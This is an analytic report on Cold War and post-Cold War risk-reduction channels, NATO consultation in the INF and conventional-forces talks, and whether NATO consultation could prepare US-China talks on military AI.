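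In June 2013, Obama and Putin announced three ways for their governments to communicate about threats to computer networks. Their computer emergency teams would exchange technical information about malicious software. Officials could use the existing Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers to ask about a suspicious incident. A secure telephone line would connect the White House cybersecurity coordinator with a senior official of Russia's Security Council. The presidents also set up a working group. They did not promise that their governments would stop hacking each other, so the measures can be judged on whether officials used these channels and whether that helped.

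No published figures show that the measures reduced attacks. The working group stopped meeting in 2014, when Washington cut back cooperation because of Russia's annexation of Crimea. The Obama administration made the best-known use of the lines on 31 October 2016, when it sent a warning through the risk reduction centres about interference in the presidential election. By then Russian hackers had stolen Democratic Party emails, which had been leaking for months. American officials saw no major attack on the voting itself a week later. The message may have contributed to that, but so may Obama's personal warning to Putin in September, and Moscow may never have planned such an attack.

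The idea revived in 2021 after criminals based in Russia attacked an American fuel pipeline and a meat processor. *Impact of ICT on the Level of Strategic Stability* (Romashkina, 2022) gives a Russian researcher's view of the consultations that followed. The two sides held five rounds and arranged to meet online over a closed channel. Russia's ambassador claimed "small but concrete results" against hackers. But the Americans mainly wanted Moscow to stop ransomware gangs, while the Russians wanted to discuss attacks on military command systems. Russia's Foreign Ministry considered binding agreements premature. Putin had earlier proposed an agreement on preventing incidents in cyberspace, modelled on the 1972 naval agreement. NSCAI had much the same idea for autonomous weapons.

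Russia arrested members of one ransomware gang in January 2022 and said Washington had requested the arrests. It invaded Ukraine the next month, and in April a Russian official said the United States had closed the channel. This complicates the American complaint about China, since Washington has also cut contact to punish a rival. Moscow and Washington continued their older practice of notifying each other of missile launches through the war. One difference is that each side wants to know about the other's launches, while a message about hacking is usually an accusation.

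### The Obama-Xi pledge

In September 2015, Obama and Xi promised that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for its companies' commercial advantage. The promise did not cover spying for military or political purposes. The two governments also agreed to answer requests for help with investigations and to hold regular ministerial talks on cybercrime, backed by a hotline.

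The best-known measurement comes from the American security company FireEye, which tracked 72 groups that it believed were based in China. It saw about 60 successful break-ins a month in early 2013 and fewer than ten by May 2016. The victims were in the United States and 25 other countries. FireEye's figures did not separate commercial theft from other spying.

FireEye dated the decline from the middle of 2014, more than a year before the pledge, so the pledge is unlikely to be the only cause. American pressure is another possible explanation. In May 2014 the Justice Department charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies, and shortly before Xi's 2015 visit the administration let it be known that it was preparing sanctions. Xi also had domestic reasons to act. He was reorganising the armed forces and fighting corruption, and hackers who sold stolen secrets on the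 side were a problem for both efforts.

It is also possible that the hackers became harder to catch. In a hypothetical case, if they made 100 break-ins a month and investigators detected 60% of them, there would be 60 known cases. If the hackers then made only 50 break-ins and investigators detected 20%, there would be ten. Known cases would have fallen by five-sixths, although break-ins had fallen by only half. Many analysts did think that Chinese hacking had become more professional as work moved from the army to the civilian intelligence service.

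The most plausible account combines these explanations. Washington threatened a penalty that mattered to Xi, and he could avoid it by giving up a kind of hacking that he already wanted to control. His pledge to do so gave American officials a standard they could cite afterwards.

It did not last. Another security company, CrowdStrike, reported attempted intrusions at seven American companies within weeks, and in November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, said China had gone well beyond the agreement. China denied it. The wording made a violation hard to prove, because the ban applied only to theft intended to help companies. Stolen plans for a jet engine, for example, are useful to both an airline supplier and an air force, so the theft alone does not show which one it was meant to help.

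A change in American policy may also have weakened the incentive. Let *g* be China's gain from stealing secrets, *d* the chance that Washington identifies the thief, and *S* the extra punishment that follows. Restraint pays when

*dS* > *g*.

In 2018 the Trump administration began imposing tariffs on Chinese goods, citing hacking among its reasons. Once China expected tariffs whether or not it hacked, it had less to lose by hacking. A pledge on military AI could weaken in the same way if Washington had already used its main penalties in disputes over trade or chips.

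### Kühn and Williams on behavioral arms control

Kühn and Williams would build on such arrangements. They define behavioral arms control as informal initiatives to reduce military risk by "focusing on the actions, rather than the capabilities, that can lead to escalation". The two governments would make joint or parallel declarations instead of treaties, so they would not need the US Senate's approval or Chinese consent to inspections. The measures would cover several kinds of military activity, and other countries could join.

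Their proposals include discouraging cyberattacks on nuclear command networks, keeping human oversight of AI in those networks, and notifying each other of missile launches. They argue that this approach suits Beijing because it does not start with verified limits on nuclear weapons, which China rejects, and would let China appear as a responsible great power. Their model is the parallel announcements of 1991 and 1992, through which Washington and Moscow each withdrew many short-range nuclear weapons without a treaty.

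Some later events support Kühn and Williams. The Lima statement of November 2024, issued seven months after they wrote, was an informal joint declaration on a subject they had recommended. Two months earlier, China had given Washington some advance notice of a long-range missile test over the Pacific, which no agreement required it to do. Contacts have grown since Trump returned to office, although Kühn and Williams had worried that his re-election might fundamentally change American policy.

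Other evidence is discouraging. In July 2024, China suspended the arms control talks that had been seen as an opening, citing American arms sales to Taiwan. The 2014 memoranda were also a form of behavioral arms control, though they weren't called that, and the surge in dangerous intercepts happened while they were in force. Even the 1991 precedent is mixed, since the announcements included no inspections and the United States later accused Russia of not keeping its side.

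Kühn and Williams say that the measures must impose "meaningful constraints" and not be merely symbolic. Informality makes an agreement easier to reach but also easier to abandon, and it does not provide those constraints. Another weakness, which they acknowledge, is that someone has to decide what counts as responsible behaviour. American officials might call a patrol near Hainan responsible if the crew follows the rules, while Chinese officials would say the crew should not be there. A rule about distance can work despite that disagreement, unlike a general promise to act responsibly.

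Their case is therefore strongest for narrow rules whose violation the other side can see, and weaker for human oversight of nuclear AI, which outsiders can barely check. They also warn that allies such as South Korea and Australia may fear that China will use bilateral talks to divide them from Washington.

### When officials answer and governments keep their word

Officials seem most likely to answer a call when doing so concedes nothing. The calls of 2001 and 2023 came while each government was blaming the other, and a Chinese official who answered risked saying something that his leaders would later reject. A standard "under investigation" message that leaders had approved in advance would reduce that risk. Washington and Beijing could use the unfinished crisis memorandum to authorize officials to send it.

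Regular, routine use also helps, because Beijing gains little publicity from refusing a weekly technical message but a lot from refusing a defence secretary. American officials have sometimes made this worse by publicly pleading for calls, which showed Beijing how much a refusal would hurt. Routine use does not fully protect a channel, since China also cancelled working meetings in 2022.

Governments keep promises about their behaviour when they have their own reasons to and when breaking them would bring consequences they could otherwise avoid. Both conditions apparently held for Xi in 2015. For uncrewed boats, the wish to avoid an accidental war is part of the motive, but Washington and Beijing have not settled what the consequences of a violation would be. A penalty would work best if the government imposing it were ready to lift it once the other side complied.

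## How did NATO consultation shape earlier arms talks with Moscow?

NATO has treated talks with its adversary as part of its work since December 1967. France had left the alliance's military command the year before, and some governments doubted that NATO still had a purpose. NATO's *The Future Tasks of the Alliance* (1967), usually called the Harmel Report after the Belgian foreign minister who proposed it, gave the allies the two tasks of keeping enough military strength to deter an attack and seeking a more stable relationship with the Soviet bloc. It called these tasks "not contradictory but complementary", reasoning that allies who felt secure could pursue détente more effectively. NATO (2007) later said the report expressed the views of the smaller members, who wanted détente to count as much as defence.

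The Harmel Report left allies free to set their own policies and made NATO a "clearing house", where each could first learn what the others wanted, rather than a negotiator. NATO is still not a party to any arms control treaty, so its influence depends on its members persuading one another, and above all the United States. The missile talks of 1981 to 1987 tested this influence most fully. The allies changed the timing of American offers and protected some of their own interests, but the final treaty was closer to an American proposal that several of them had tried to soften.

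### Telling allies and asking them

Every ally has an ambassador on the North Atlantic Council, NATO's main decision-making body, which also meets at the level of ministers and national leaders. The Council adopts a text without a vote if no ally objects, so Iceland can block a NATO position as easily as Britain can. But no ally can use this rule to stop the United States from talking to Moscow, because such talks do not need a NATO decision. Defence ministers discuss nuclear weapons separately in the Nuclear Planning Group, which dates from 1966 and includes every ally except France.

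Officials use "consultation" for two different practices. Washington can tell its allies about a decision shortly before announcing it, which gives them little more than time to prepare their parliaments. Or it can show them the options while it is still choosing, so that an objection may change the result. An ally may not know until afterwards which kind it took part in, as British diplomats discovered in 1981.

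### The decision of 1979

In the mid-1970s the Soviet Union began replacing its old medium-range missiles with the SS-20, which the INF Treaty later banned. Bohlen, Burns and colleagues (2012), four former American officials, write in their history, *The Treaty on Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces*, that Washington did not find the missile especially threatening because American long-range weapons already countered it. The concern came from the West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, who warned in a 1977 speech in London that the superpowers were about to agree on equality in long-range weapons while the Soviet advantage in Europe kept growing.

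NATO's foreign and defence ministers agreed on a response on 12 December 1979. According to their communiqué, NATO (1979), the United States would deploy 572 missiles in Europe (108 Pershing II ballistic missiles and 464 ground-launched cruise missiles). It would also offer Moscow talks on limiting such missiles. The first missiles would arrive in late 1983 unless the talks made them unnecessary. West Germany would host all the Pershing IIs and some of the cruise missiles, and the rest would go to Britain, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands.

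The allies influenced even the choice of weapon. West Germany refused to be the only host, but the Pershing II would have reached less Soviet territory from anywhere else. Bohlen and colleagues explain that the Americans therefore put the Tomahawk, a naval cruise missile, on a mobile launcher that other countries could accept.

The communiqué also set principles for the talks. The two superpowers would negotiate alone, starting with land-based missiles, and any limits had to be equal and verifiable. A new high-level body, soon named the Special Consultative Group (SCG), would follow the negotiations and report to ministers. An American chaired it, and officials from allied capitals attended.

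These principles hid a disagreement about what the missiles were for. *“The Most Staunch and Dependable of the Allies”?*, Barton's study of British government files, contrasts Schmidt with Michael Quinlan, a senior official at the British defence ministry. Schmidt wanted to correct an imbalance, so NATO would need no new missiles if the Soviet Union removed its own. Quinlan thought NATO needed them in any case, because it had too few options between small battlefield nuclear weapons and all-out nuclear war. The Dutch wanted to announce that a deal could cancel the whole deployment, but Britain and the United States refused. The ministers settled on "equality", which could mean 572 missiles on each side or none.

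### The zero option

President Ronald Reagan's administration took office in January 1981 and was in no hurry to negotiate. The delay was dangerous for Schmidt, whose party was turning against the missiles. In May he threatened to resign if it withdrew its support. British ministers pressed his case in Washington. At a White House meeting on 30 April, Secretary of State Alexander Haig cited their warning that European leaders could not keep public support for the missiles without a date for talks. Reagan let Haig promise that talks would begin by the end of the year. Pentagon officials had wanted to wait, so the allies changed American policy, at least on timing.

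They had less success with the content of the offer. By October the SCG had reached a consensus on "zero plus", under which NATO would aim to eliminate the missiles on both sides but would accept an equal limit above zero. The Pentagon preferred to offer only zero. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger told Reagan that Moscow would take the blame for refusing, and that the Europeans would then have no alternative to the new missiles. British officials thought that a zero-only offer "would make nonsense of the processes of consultation", and their contacts in the State Department assured them it would not happen. They learned on 18 November, the day Reagan announced the offer, that he had chosen zero-only.

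The result was less of a defeat for West Germany. Geiger, in *Controversies Over the Double Zero Option*, shows that Schmidt's government had lobbied for a zero option throughout 1981, and Schmidt claimed on television that the Americans had adopted it after long talks with Bonn. Schmidt hoped it would calm his voters and perhaps lead to a deal, while some Pentagon officials liked it because they expected Moscow to refuse.

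British Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher praised the offer in public, although she had doubts about it. She had already secured what mattered most to her, because in September the American chairman of the SCG had promised that Washington would neither count British and French nuclear weapons in the talks nor compensate Moscow for them. The United States kept that promise throughout the talks.

### A walk in the woods and an interim offer

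The chief American negotiator, Paul Nitze, feared that allied governments would back out before the missiles arrived. In July 1982, on a walk outside Geneva, he offered his Soviet counterpart, Yuli Kvitsinsky, a private compromise. Each side would keep 75 launchers in Europe, and the United States would give up the Pershing II. An American cruise missile launcher carried four warheads and an SS-20 carried three, so NATO would have had 300 warheads to the Soviet Union's 225, but its missiles would have been much slower.

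Nitze tried to save allied unity through a deal with Moscow that the allies did not know about. He had not cleared his papers with the White House or the State Department, according to *A Walk in the Woods, 1981–1984*, a chapter of the Nitze biography *America's Cold Warrior*. A White House aide warned that allies could accuse the administration of double-dealing. The Pentagon objected to losing the Pershing II, and Moscow did not accept the plan either. London first heard of it in October.

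Many European voters took the all-or-nothing offer as a sign that Washington did not want an agreement. British diplomats quietly began work on a fallback position with Richard Burt, the new chairman of the SCG. They discouraged a joint European campaign because they thought it would help the opponents of any change. Thatcher wrote to Reagan in February 1983, and on 23 March he told her that the United States would negotiate an interim agreement with equal limits above zero. This was close to the zero plus position he had not adopted 16 months earlier.

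Richard Perle, the Pentagon official most opposed to the change, accused the British of mobilising Europe against the administration. Barton finds little evidence of a conspiracy, and thinks the new West German chancellor, Helmut Kohl, had more influence on the timing. Reagan also faced pressure from Congress, where a campaign to freeze nuclear arsenals was gaining support. Even so, British officials had presented their ideas to the Americans about six months before the decision, which is much better evidence of influence than a summit statement praising allied unity.

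On the day he wrote to Thatcher, Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme on shooting down missiles. British officials called the announcement a "complete and unwelcome surprise". The programme could change the basis of nuclear deterrence in Europe if it worked, yet Reagan had not asked the allies about it. He consulted them much more when he needed their territory and public support.

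Consultation also had a public relations purpose. FCO (1983), a British telegram about an allied meeting that September, records general support for further American proposals, though the Danish official doubted they went far enough and the Greek official had no instructions. Burt hoped allied capitals would endorse the proposals promptly and stress how intensive the consultation had been. In December the SCG published a detailed account of the talks. A British minister cited that account three years later in Hansard's *Nuclear Forces*.

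Shortly before the West German parliament voted on deploying the missiles in November 1983, Moscow told allied governments that the United States had proposed what was really an informal Soviet suggestion. Time's *A Soviet Walkout* judged that the ploy could have confused the vote if it had worked. Parliament approved the deployment on 22 November, and the talks collapsed when the Soviet delegation left Geneva the next day.

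### Bonn's dilemma in 1987

The talks resumed under Gorbachev in March 1985, and over the next two years he dropped one Soviet demand after another. In April 1987 he offered to abolish missiles with ranges of 500 to 1,000 kilometres as well as the longer-range ones, which became known as "double zero". This alarmed West German conservatives because the remaining land-based nuclear weapons would have ranges below 500 kilometres, so in a war they would land mostly on German soil, east or west.

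US Secretary of State George Shultz told the allies that they could accept the offer or deploy new missiles of that shorter range, but no West German government could easily have defended a second deployment. Britain, Italy and France came round to the offer in May, leaving Bonn isolated. Soviet negotiators waited in Geneva because the Americans had said they had to consult their allies before answering. Kohl's coalition gave way on 1 June, and NATO's foreign ministers approved the offer at a meeting on 11 and 12 June.

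Consultation was therefore more than a formality in 1987, since a superpower negotiation paused for about eight weeks while one ally made up its mind. Kohl got little of what he first asked for, but the ministers adopted his coalition's wording almost exactly, and Reagan promised him a broader NATO arms control plan that would include talks on the shortest-range weapons. The alliance adopted such a plan in May 1989, well after the missile treaty had entered into force.

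Another obstacle was West Germany's 72 older Pershing IA missiles, which Moscow also wanted gone. West Germany owned the missiles, but the United States held their nuclear warheads. Washington replied that a treaty between two countries could not cover a third country's weapons, the same argument it used for British and French forces. Kohl resolved the dispute in August by announcing that he would scrap the missiles in parallel with the treaty. Bohlen and colleagues think he had little choice, because West Germany would otherwise have been the only NATO country with missiles of that range. The treaty's text preserved what they call the "polite fiction" that the German missiles were a separate matter.

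| Issue | What allies wanted | What Washington did |
|---|---|---|
| Start of talks, 1981 | An early date | Promised talks by the end of the year |
| Opening offer, 1981 | Zero as the aim, with equal limits above it acceptable | Offered only zero |
| British and French weapons | No limits and no compensation for Moscow | Agreed, and held to it throughout |
| Interim agreement, 1983 | A more flexible offer | Adopted one in March |
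| Missile defence, 1983 | Not asked | Announced the programme without them |
| Shorter-range missiles, 1987 | Kohl's party wanted to keep some | Waited for Bonn, but pressed it to accept zero |

### Preparing the talks on conventional forces

Allied governments had a larger part in the talks on tanks, artillery and aircraft, because many of the weapons were their own. Even in an earlier negotiation on troops in Central Europe, which had gone on since 1973 without result, the allies had to agree among themselves on each Western draft. NATO (1982), a paper clearing one of these drafts, records that countries on the alliance's northern and southern edges feared Soviet forces might increase in nearby military districts, such as Leningrad and Odessa. The allies let the draft go forward on condition that they could propose extra protection for these countries later.

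In May 1986 NATO foreign ministers created a High Level Task Force to prepare a new negotiation covering all of Europe. France took part, although it stayed out of the Nuclear Planning Group. It also caused one of the main delays because, as Geiger recounts, it wanted neutral countries at the table and the United States did not. In the end only the 23 members of the two alliances negotiated, but they did so within the wider European security process, which included the neutral countries.

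The task force also had to agree on numbers. When the talks opened in March 1989, NATO proposed that each alliance keep no more than 20,000 tanks, and that figure went into the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe in November 1990. The treaty also set special limits for an outer zone that included Leningrad, Odessa and the Caucasus, giving the edge countries protection much like what they had asked for in 1982.

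The talks on conventional forces in Europe are the strongest case for preparing a position inside NATO first. The allies took almost three years to prepare, but then negotiated quickly from a detailed common text. Gorbachev also deserves a good deal of the credit. He had announced large unilateral cuts in December 1988, before the talks began, and by 1990 the Warsaw Pact was falling apart.

### When Washington went ahead alone

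The first hotline between Washington and Moscow did not require prior consultation with NATO allies. American and Soviet diplomats signed the agreement in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. The cable ran through London and Copenhagen, but neither Britain nor Denmark was a party to the agreement. The allies had little to object to, since the hotline limited no weapons and made an accidental war less likely for them too.

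The first strategic arms talks, from 1969 to 1972, were also bilateral, although they mattered more to the allies. American officials briefed the North Atlantic Council on them. But Henry Kissinger, the president's national security adviser, settled important points through a private channel with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. He hid the channel even from the American delegation and its chief negotiator, so the allies had little chance to shape those points. Washington still protected the allies' main interest by refusing to include American aircraft based in Europe. But it had its own military reasons for refusing, so this is weak evidence of allied influence.

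The worst failure of consultation came at Reykjavik on 11 and 12 October 1986. Reagan and Gorbachev discussed abolishing all ballistic missiles within ten years and, at one point, all nuclear weapons. Reagan had not asked the allies about either idea. NATO relied on the threat of nuclear use to deter an attack by the Soviet Union's larger conventional forces, and Britain was buying American Trident missiles for its own submarines. Ten days after the summit, NATO defence ministers met in Scotland and approved new guidelines for using nuclear weapons.

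The larger bargain failed because Reagan would not accept limits on missile defence. The allies had no chance to object, so they played no part in its failure. Thatcher was able to influence what came next only because the summit had failed. She flew to Camp David in November and obtained a statement that gave priority to more modest cuts and reaffirmed NATO's reliance on nuclear deterrence.

Reykjavik also complicates the case for consultation because the meeting that shocked the allies still produced progress. Gorbachev accepted the removal of all medium-range missiles from Europe, and the Americans could respond easily because they had discussed that subject with the allies for years. The surprise was most alarming on subjects where no common position existed.

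### Did consultation produce the missile treaty?

Consultation seems unlikely to fully explain why the missile negotiations succeeded, though Bohlen and colleagues believe they "could not have succeeded" without it. The allies consulted intensively from 1981 to 1983, but the talks achieved almost nothing in those years. The Foreign Service Journal (2012) calls those rounds "ritualized time-fillers" while both sides waited to see whether NATO would deploy its missiles. The SCG was still at work when the talks succeeded in 1987, but by then the missiles had arrived and Gorbachev was in power.

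Bohlen and colleagues give both changes great weight. They suspect the talks might have gone very differently under Gorbachev's predecessors, whom they describe as inflexible and confrontational. They also find it hard to believe that Moscow would have accepted zero without the Pershing II, which it may have feared could destroy its leadership with little warning. ADST's *Paul Nitze and a Walk in the Woods* (2016), from an American archive of diplomats' oral histories, similarly credits Gorbachev and the Pershing II, along with allied unity.

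The treaty's terms support the same conclusion. The interim offer of 1983 was the allies' clearest success, but the treaty did not use it. Moscow never showed that it would sign anything that allowed American missiles in Europe. It finally accepted zero missiles, an outcome British officials had expected, and partly hoped, it would refuse.

Consultation probably did more to get the missiles deployed. Five governments had to accept them despite huge protests, and their voters were more likely to tolerate the missiles if Washington seemed to be negotiating seriously. Even a small effect on each government could matter a good deal to the alliance. To use invented numbers, if each government independently had a 90% chance of going ahead, the chance that all five would do so is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. If consultation raised each government's chance to 97%, the chance for all five would rise to about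 86%.

Governments watched one another, so their decisions were not independent, and some needed less help than others. Kohl told Washington in November 1982 that West Germany would deploy even if every other European host dropped out. The Dutch government did not finally agree to take its missiles until November 1985. Consultation was probably most useful with hesitant governments like the Dutch, but the missile that worried Moscow most was going to West Germany, where Kohl had already decided to deploy.

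Consultation also had drawbacks. The promise to exclude British and French weapons protected two allies but gave Moscow a popular argument against the American position, and the issue blocked progress until Gorbachev dropped it in October 1985. The need for allied consent also gave Soviet leaders a reason to wait, since a single election in Western Europe might stop the missile deployment without any Soviet concessions. The Soviet Union might have been more willing to bargain in those years if the United States had acted more independently of its allies.

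### What depended on allied soil

The allies had so much influence over these talks largely because Washington needed their territory to host the missiles. A government that could refuse them could ask for something in return, such as an early start to negotiations. The deployment also gave NATO something to trade. Washington gave the allies a smaller role when it negotiated over missiles in American silos, because it had no comparable need for their bases.

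Verification also required the allies' consent, because Soviet inspectors would have to visit bases in Western Europe. Three days after Reagan and Gorbachev signed the INF Treaty, Shultz signed a separate agreement with the five host countries to let the inspectors in. The allies had even more power in the talks on conventional forces, because they had to give up weapons of their own.

Governments could also have influence without hosting missiles. France took none, but its president, François Mitterrand, helped Kohl by telling the West German parliament in January 1983 that he supported the deployment. When Moscow wanted to keep some SS-20s in Asia, officials from Japan, which was not in NATO, complained that Europe would become safer while their country remained a target. Washington had insisted on worldwide limits from the start, and in July 1987 Gorbachev agreed to give up the Asian missiles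 as well.

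## Can NATO consultation prepare talks on military AI today?

NATO could do some of the technical preparation for talks on military AI, but it is poorly placed to settle an American negotiating position. It has agreed principles for using AI, a network of test centres and long practice in writing common procedures for its members' armed forces, but the American government does not want to agree rules on AI there. Washington reached its 2026 understandings with China without any public sign that it had consulted its allies first, while NATO's own meetings were about adopting AI, with very little discussion of limiting it. The best precedent for starting with allies is a promise about nuclear weapons that three NATO members made outside NATO in 2022.

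### Principles and test centres

Allied defence ministers adopted NATO's first AI strategy in October 2021. The text that NATO published commits members to six principles for military AI:

- lawfulness, which includes humanitarian and human rights law;
- responsibility and accountability, so that a human clearly answers for what the system does;
- explainability and traceability, so that people can review how it works;
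- reliability, meaning that it has defined uses and its owners test it for those uses throughout its life;
- governability, which includes the ability to detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off;
- bias mitigation, in both the software and its data.

Governability matters most for accidents between rivals, since a patrol boat that its operator can shut down is less likely to start a war. But the principle requires only "appropriate human-machine interaction". One ally could let a drone fire without human approval while another forbids it, and both could claim to comply. Russia might reject even the less contentious principles, since it has already rejected "reliability" as too subjective to be a standard.

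David van Weel, then the NATO official responsible for new technologies, told an American audience in December 2021 that "principles are nice, but they need to be verifiable as well," according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. He wanted test centres near universities, where allies developing military AI could check it against common standards. He hoped that if 30 democracies made their industries follow those standards, the rest of the world might eventually adopt them.

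NATO has built part of this. Its innovation accelerator, DIANA, has a network of affiliated test centres, and in October 2022 ministers created a Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board to turn the principles into a certification standard. But NATO's revised strategy of July 2024 still listed a baseline of good practice for testing and certification as something to develop, and said NATO needed to learn more about who had the skills to test and certify.

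The owner of a system brings it to these centres hoping that it will pass. An inspector from a rival country would have a much harder job, because the owner would have secrets to protect and perhaps a violation to hide. The centres are therefore more useful for the exchange of test methods that Colin Kahl proposed to China than for verifying limits. Allied engineers who had agreed how to test a boat's emergency stop could share the procedure with Beijing without handing over the boat.

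### Stoltenberg's offer to China

In April 2023 Jens Stoltenberg, then NATO's secretary general, told the alliance's annual arms control conference that the next step was to engage China on the allied principles and "perhaps agree on some rules of the road for responsible use". The Japan Times reported that he also said his staff were in regular contact with officials in Beijing. No NATO leader has come closer to proposing that allies agree on military AI first and then talk to rivals, although Stoltenberg seems to have meant NATO itself, rather than the United States, to negotiate.

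No negotiation followed, as far as the public record shows. Under the 2024 strategy, NATO is to use its "convening power" to influence international norms, but the strategy names only friendly governments, international organisations, companies and universities as partners, and does not mention China. In the same week, allied leaders called China a "decisive enabler" of Russia's war in Ukraine and urged it to discuss strategic risk reduction. China resented the accusation and did not accept the invitation.

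The same conference met in Berlin in March 2026, for the 20th time. In a speech that NATO (2026) published, Stoltenberg's successor, Mark Rutte, described AI mainly as a way to improve verification and strengthen deterrence, and acknowledged that new technologies bring risks. NATO could well contribute to verifying weapons with AI, but inspecting AI itself is a different subject. Stoltenberg had offered China a share in writing the rules, whereas at the Non-Proliferation Treaty conference the next month, Ambassador Boris Ruge called on Beijing to be more open about its nuclear programme, according to NATO (2026).

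The Ankara summit of 7–8 July did not take up AI arms control. *The Ankara Summit Declaration* from NATO mentions AI once, in a sentence on "adopting powerful AI models" and building a common cloud for warfighting. It does not mention China, arms control or rules for AI. The summary of decisions from NATO (2026) also lists an investment of more than $40 billion over five years in defences against drones. When foreign ministers met on 2 December, less than two weeks after the Shenzhen summit, NATO (2026) listed their subjects as Euro-Atlantic security, deterrence and defence, and support for Ukraine. They may have privately discussed Trump's talks with Xi.

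NATO will not hold a summit in 2027, according to *NATO After Ankara* (2026), a commentary from the International Centre for Defence and Security (ICDS) in Estonia. The allies could still agree a position on AI talks, because ministers can do so without a summit. Ministers adopted the missile decision of 1979 and the AI strategy of 2021.

### The nuclear promise of 2022

In a paper for the 2022 Non-Proliferation Treaty conference, the United States, Britain and France promised to maintain human control over both "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. In May 2024 the United States asked China and Russia to make the same promise, and that November in Lima, Xi affirmed human control of the decision itself. China had accepted a similar commitment a little over two years after the three allies agreed on their text.

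The allied promise may have influenced Beijing, and it probably helped Washington ask China to commit to human control. An American official could present human control as a standard that three nuclear powers already followed, which is easier to accept than a demand aimed at China alone. The Lima sentence also resembles the allied one, since both refer to maintaining human control.

But China did not join the United States in endorsing the document from a September 2024 summit on responsible military AI in Seoul, which contained much the same sentence as the allied wording, including the word "informing". Two months later, Xi accepted a shorter version in a meeting with Biden. He may have objected to "informing", which would cover early warning, or to something else in the Seoul document. He may also have preferred to make the concession to an American president.

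China also had its own reasons to make the promise. Its leaders have always insisted on tight political control of nuclear weapons, so they gave up almost nothing by making it. Chinese officials have not said publicly what persuaded them. The evidence supports the claim that the allies gave Washington a tested sentence to offer, but it does not show that their unity changed Beijing's mind. Russia did not make a comparable statement until 2026, and it used its own wording.

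Even friendly states found it hard to agree on the sentence about human control over nuclear weapons decisions. The United States included it in the first version of its political declaration on military AI in February 2023, then dropped it from the version that dozens of countries joined that November. The United States, Britain and France could agree on it fairly easily because each was describing its own practice and because they did not need the consent of every other NATO member, as they would have in the North Atlantic Council.

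### The split between Washington and Europe

The allies largely followed Washington when they adopted their six principles, which resemble a list the Pentagon had adopted for itself in 2020. In an analysis of 24 November, ICDS (2026) argued that the alliance's unity on AI had depended on American leadership, and that Europeans had assumed the AI-enabled weapons they bought from the United States would comply with the principles.

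American policy has since changed. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 treats moving too slowly as a greater risk than fielding imperfectly aligned systems. It also rejects what it calls social ideology in AI models, which fits poorly with NATO's principle on bias. National Security Presidential Memorandum-11 calls for the military to adopt the most advanced models faster and for protecting them from Chinese influence. ICDS concludes that the United States has "cast aside many of the concerns" behind NATO's strategy, and finds the differences particularly visible in arms control.

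The centre wants Europe to build its own AI industry, so a deep split suits its argument. But the American votes at the UN in 2025 and the history of the summits on responsible military AI (REAIM) support the claim that the split is deep.

| REAIM summit | Governments endorsing its text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | About 60 | Yes | No |
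| A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 | No | No |

The non-binding A Coruña declaration set out 20 principles, including human oversight of AI-enabled weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessments and training, according to Capacity's *US and China snub military AI agreement at global summit* (2026). Digital Pakistan's *US and China reject AI warfare rules at summit* reported that only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed it. *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026) quoted delegates as saying that tension between the United States and Europe, and uncertainty about where it would lead, had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. The tension may therefore have kept other countries, as well as the United States, from signing the declaration.

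Nine months later, by Bessent's account, Trump agreed with Xi that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The 20 items that the United States had declined to sign in Spain included a similar one. It may have objected to other items, but the sequence suggests that the Trump administration dislikes large multilateral texts more than it dislikes human control. In May, the administration also repeated the core of the 2022 nuclear promise. An allied position therefore looks possible on that narrow subject, but not on responsible AI more broadly.

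Other disputes have damaged the trust that consultation needs. In January, Trump threatened to take Greenland from Denmark, a NATO member, and repeated the threat before the Ankara summit. Chatham House's *What should a more European NATO look like?* (2026) argues that lost trust and higher European defence spending have put Europe on a path to greater independence, which a truce over Greenland is unlikely to reverse. During the war with Iran, Spain refused to let American forces use jointly operated bases or its airspace, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *In Ankara, Europe Faces an Accelerating U.S. Decoupling From NATO*. *Europe's Defense Dilemma* (Fix and Fiott, 2026) reports that in October Washington suspended intelligence cooperation with Ukraine, including early warning of ballistic missiles.

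To agree on a position on human control of military AI, allies would have to tell each other when their weapons may fire without human approval. A Danish official might reasonably hesitate to share that information with the Americans.

The allies also have less to bargain with than in the 1980s, when Washington needed their territory for its missiles, and they now need American software. NATO's military command bought a version of the Maven system in 2025, and Washington decides which allies may use the models best at hacking. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes how American policy on Anthropic's Mythos model swung between export controls and wider access, with Britain among the few countries that could evaluate it at first. *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* (Calcara, 2026) lists unpredictable American policy among the main barriers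 to cooperation, along with European positions on China and Washington's limited willingness to accommodate European interests.

If Europeans build their own military AI, as ICDS urges, they could gain influence over talks about it. They had the most influence over the talks on conventional forces, in which they were giving up their own tanks. For now, an agreement on military AI that did not bind the United States would leave out most of the alliance's advanced systems.

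### Did Washington ask before it talked to China?

The public record contains no sign that Washington consulted its allies before it decided on the 2026 agreements with China. The American and Chinese texts of September do not mention allies. Bessent, who proposed the incident channel to Chinese officials in New York, runs a department with little part in NATO's work. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bessent kept chip export controls out of the proposal, and describes a matter between two governments. Washington may still have briefed allied ambassadors in private, as governments often do.

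The allies lost little from this in September, because an incident channel, like the first hotline of 1963, does not limit anyone's forces. Shenzhen is more serious, because a rule on "major military actions" would raise questions for any country whose forces fight alongside American ones, starting with whether it covers joint operations.

The three-way meeting on the same day matters even more to the allies. According to Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026), in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, the three leaders promised to "conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" but set no date. Most of NATO relies on American nuclear weapons for protection, so such a dialogue could affect the allies' defence. The trip also raised new questions among the allies about Trump's closeness to Putin. Ukrainian officials and the leaders of Ukraine's main European supporters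 were due to meet two of Trump's envoys in Berlin a few hours after the Shenzhen summit, too late to change the declaration.

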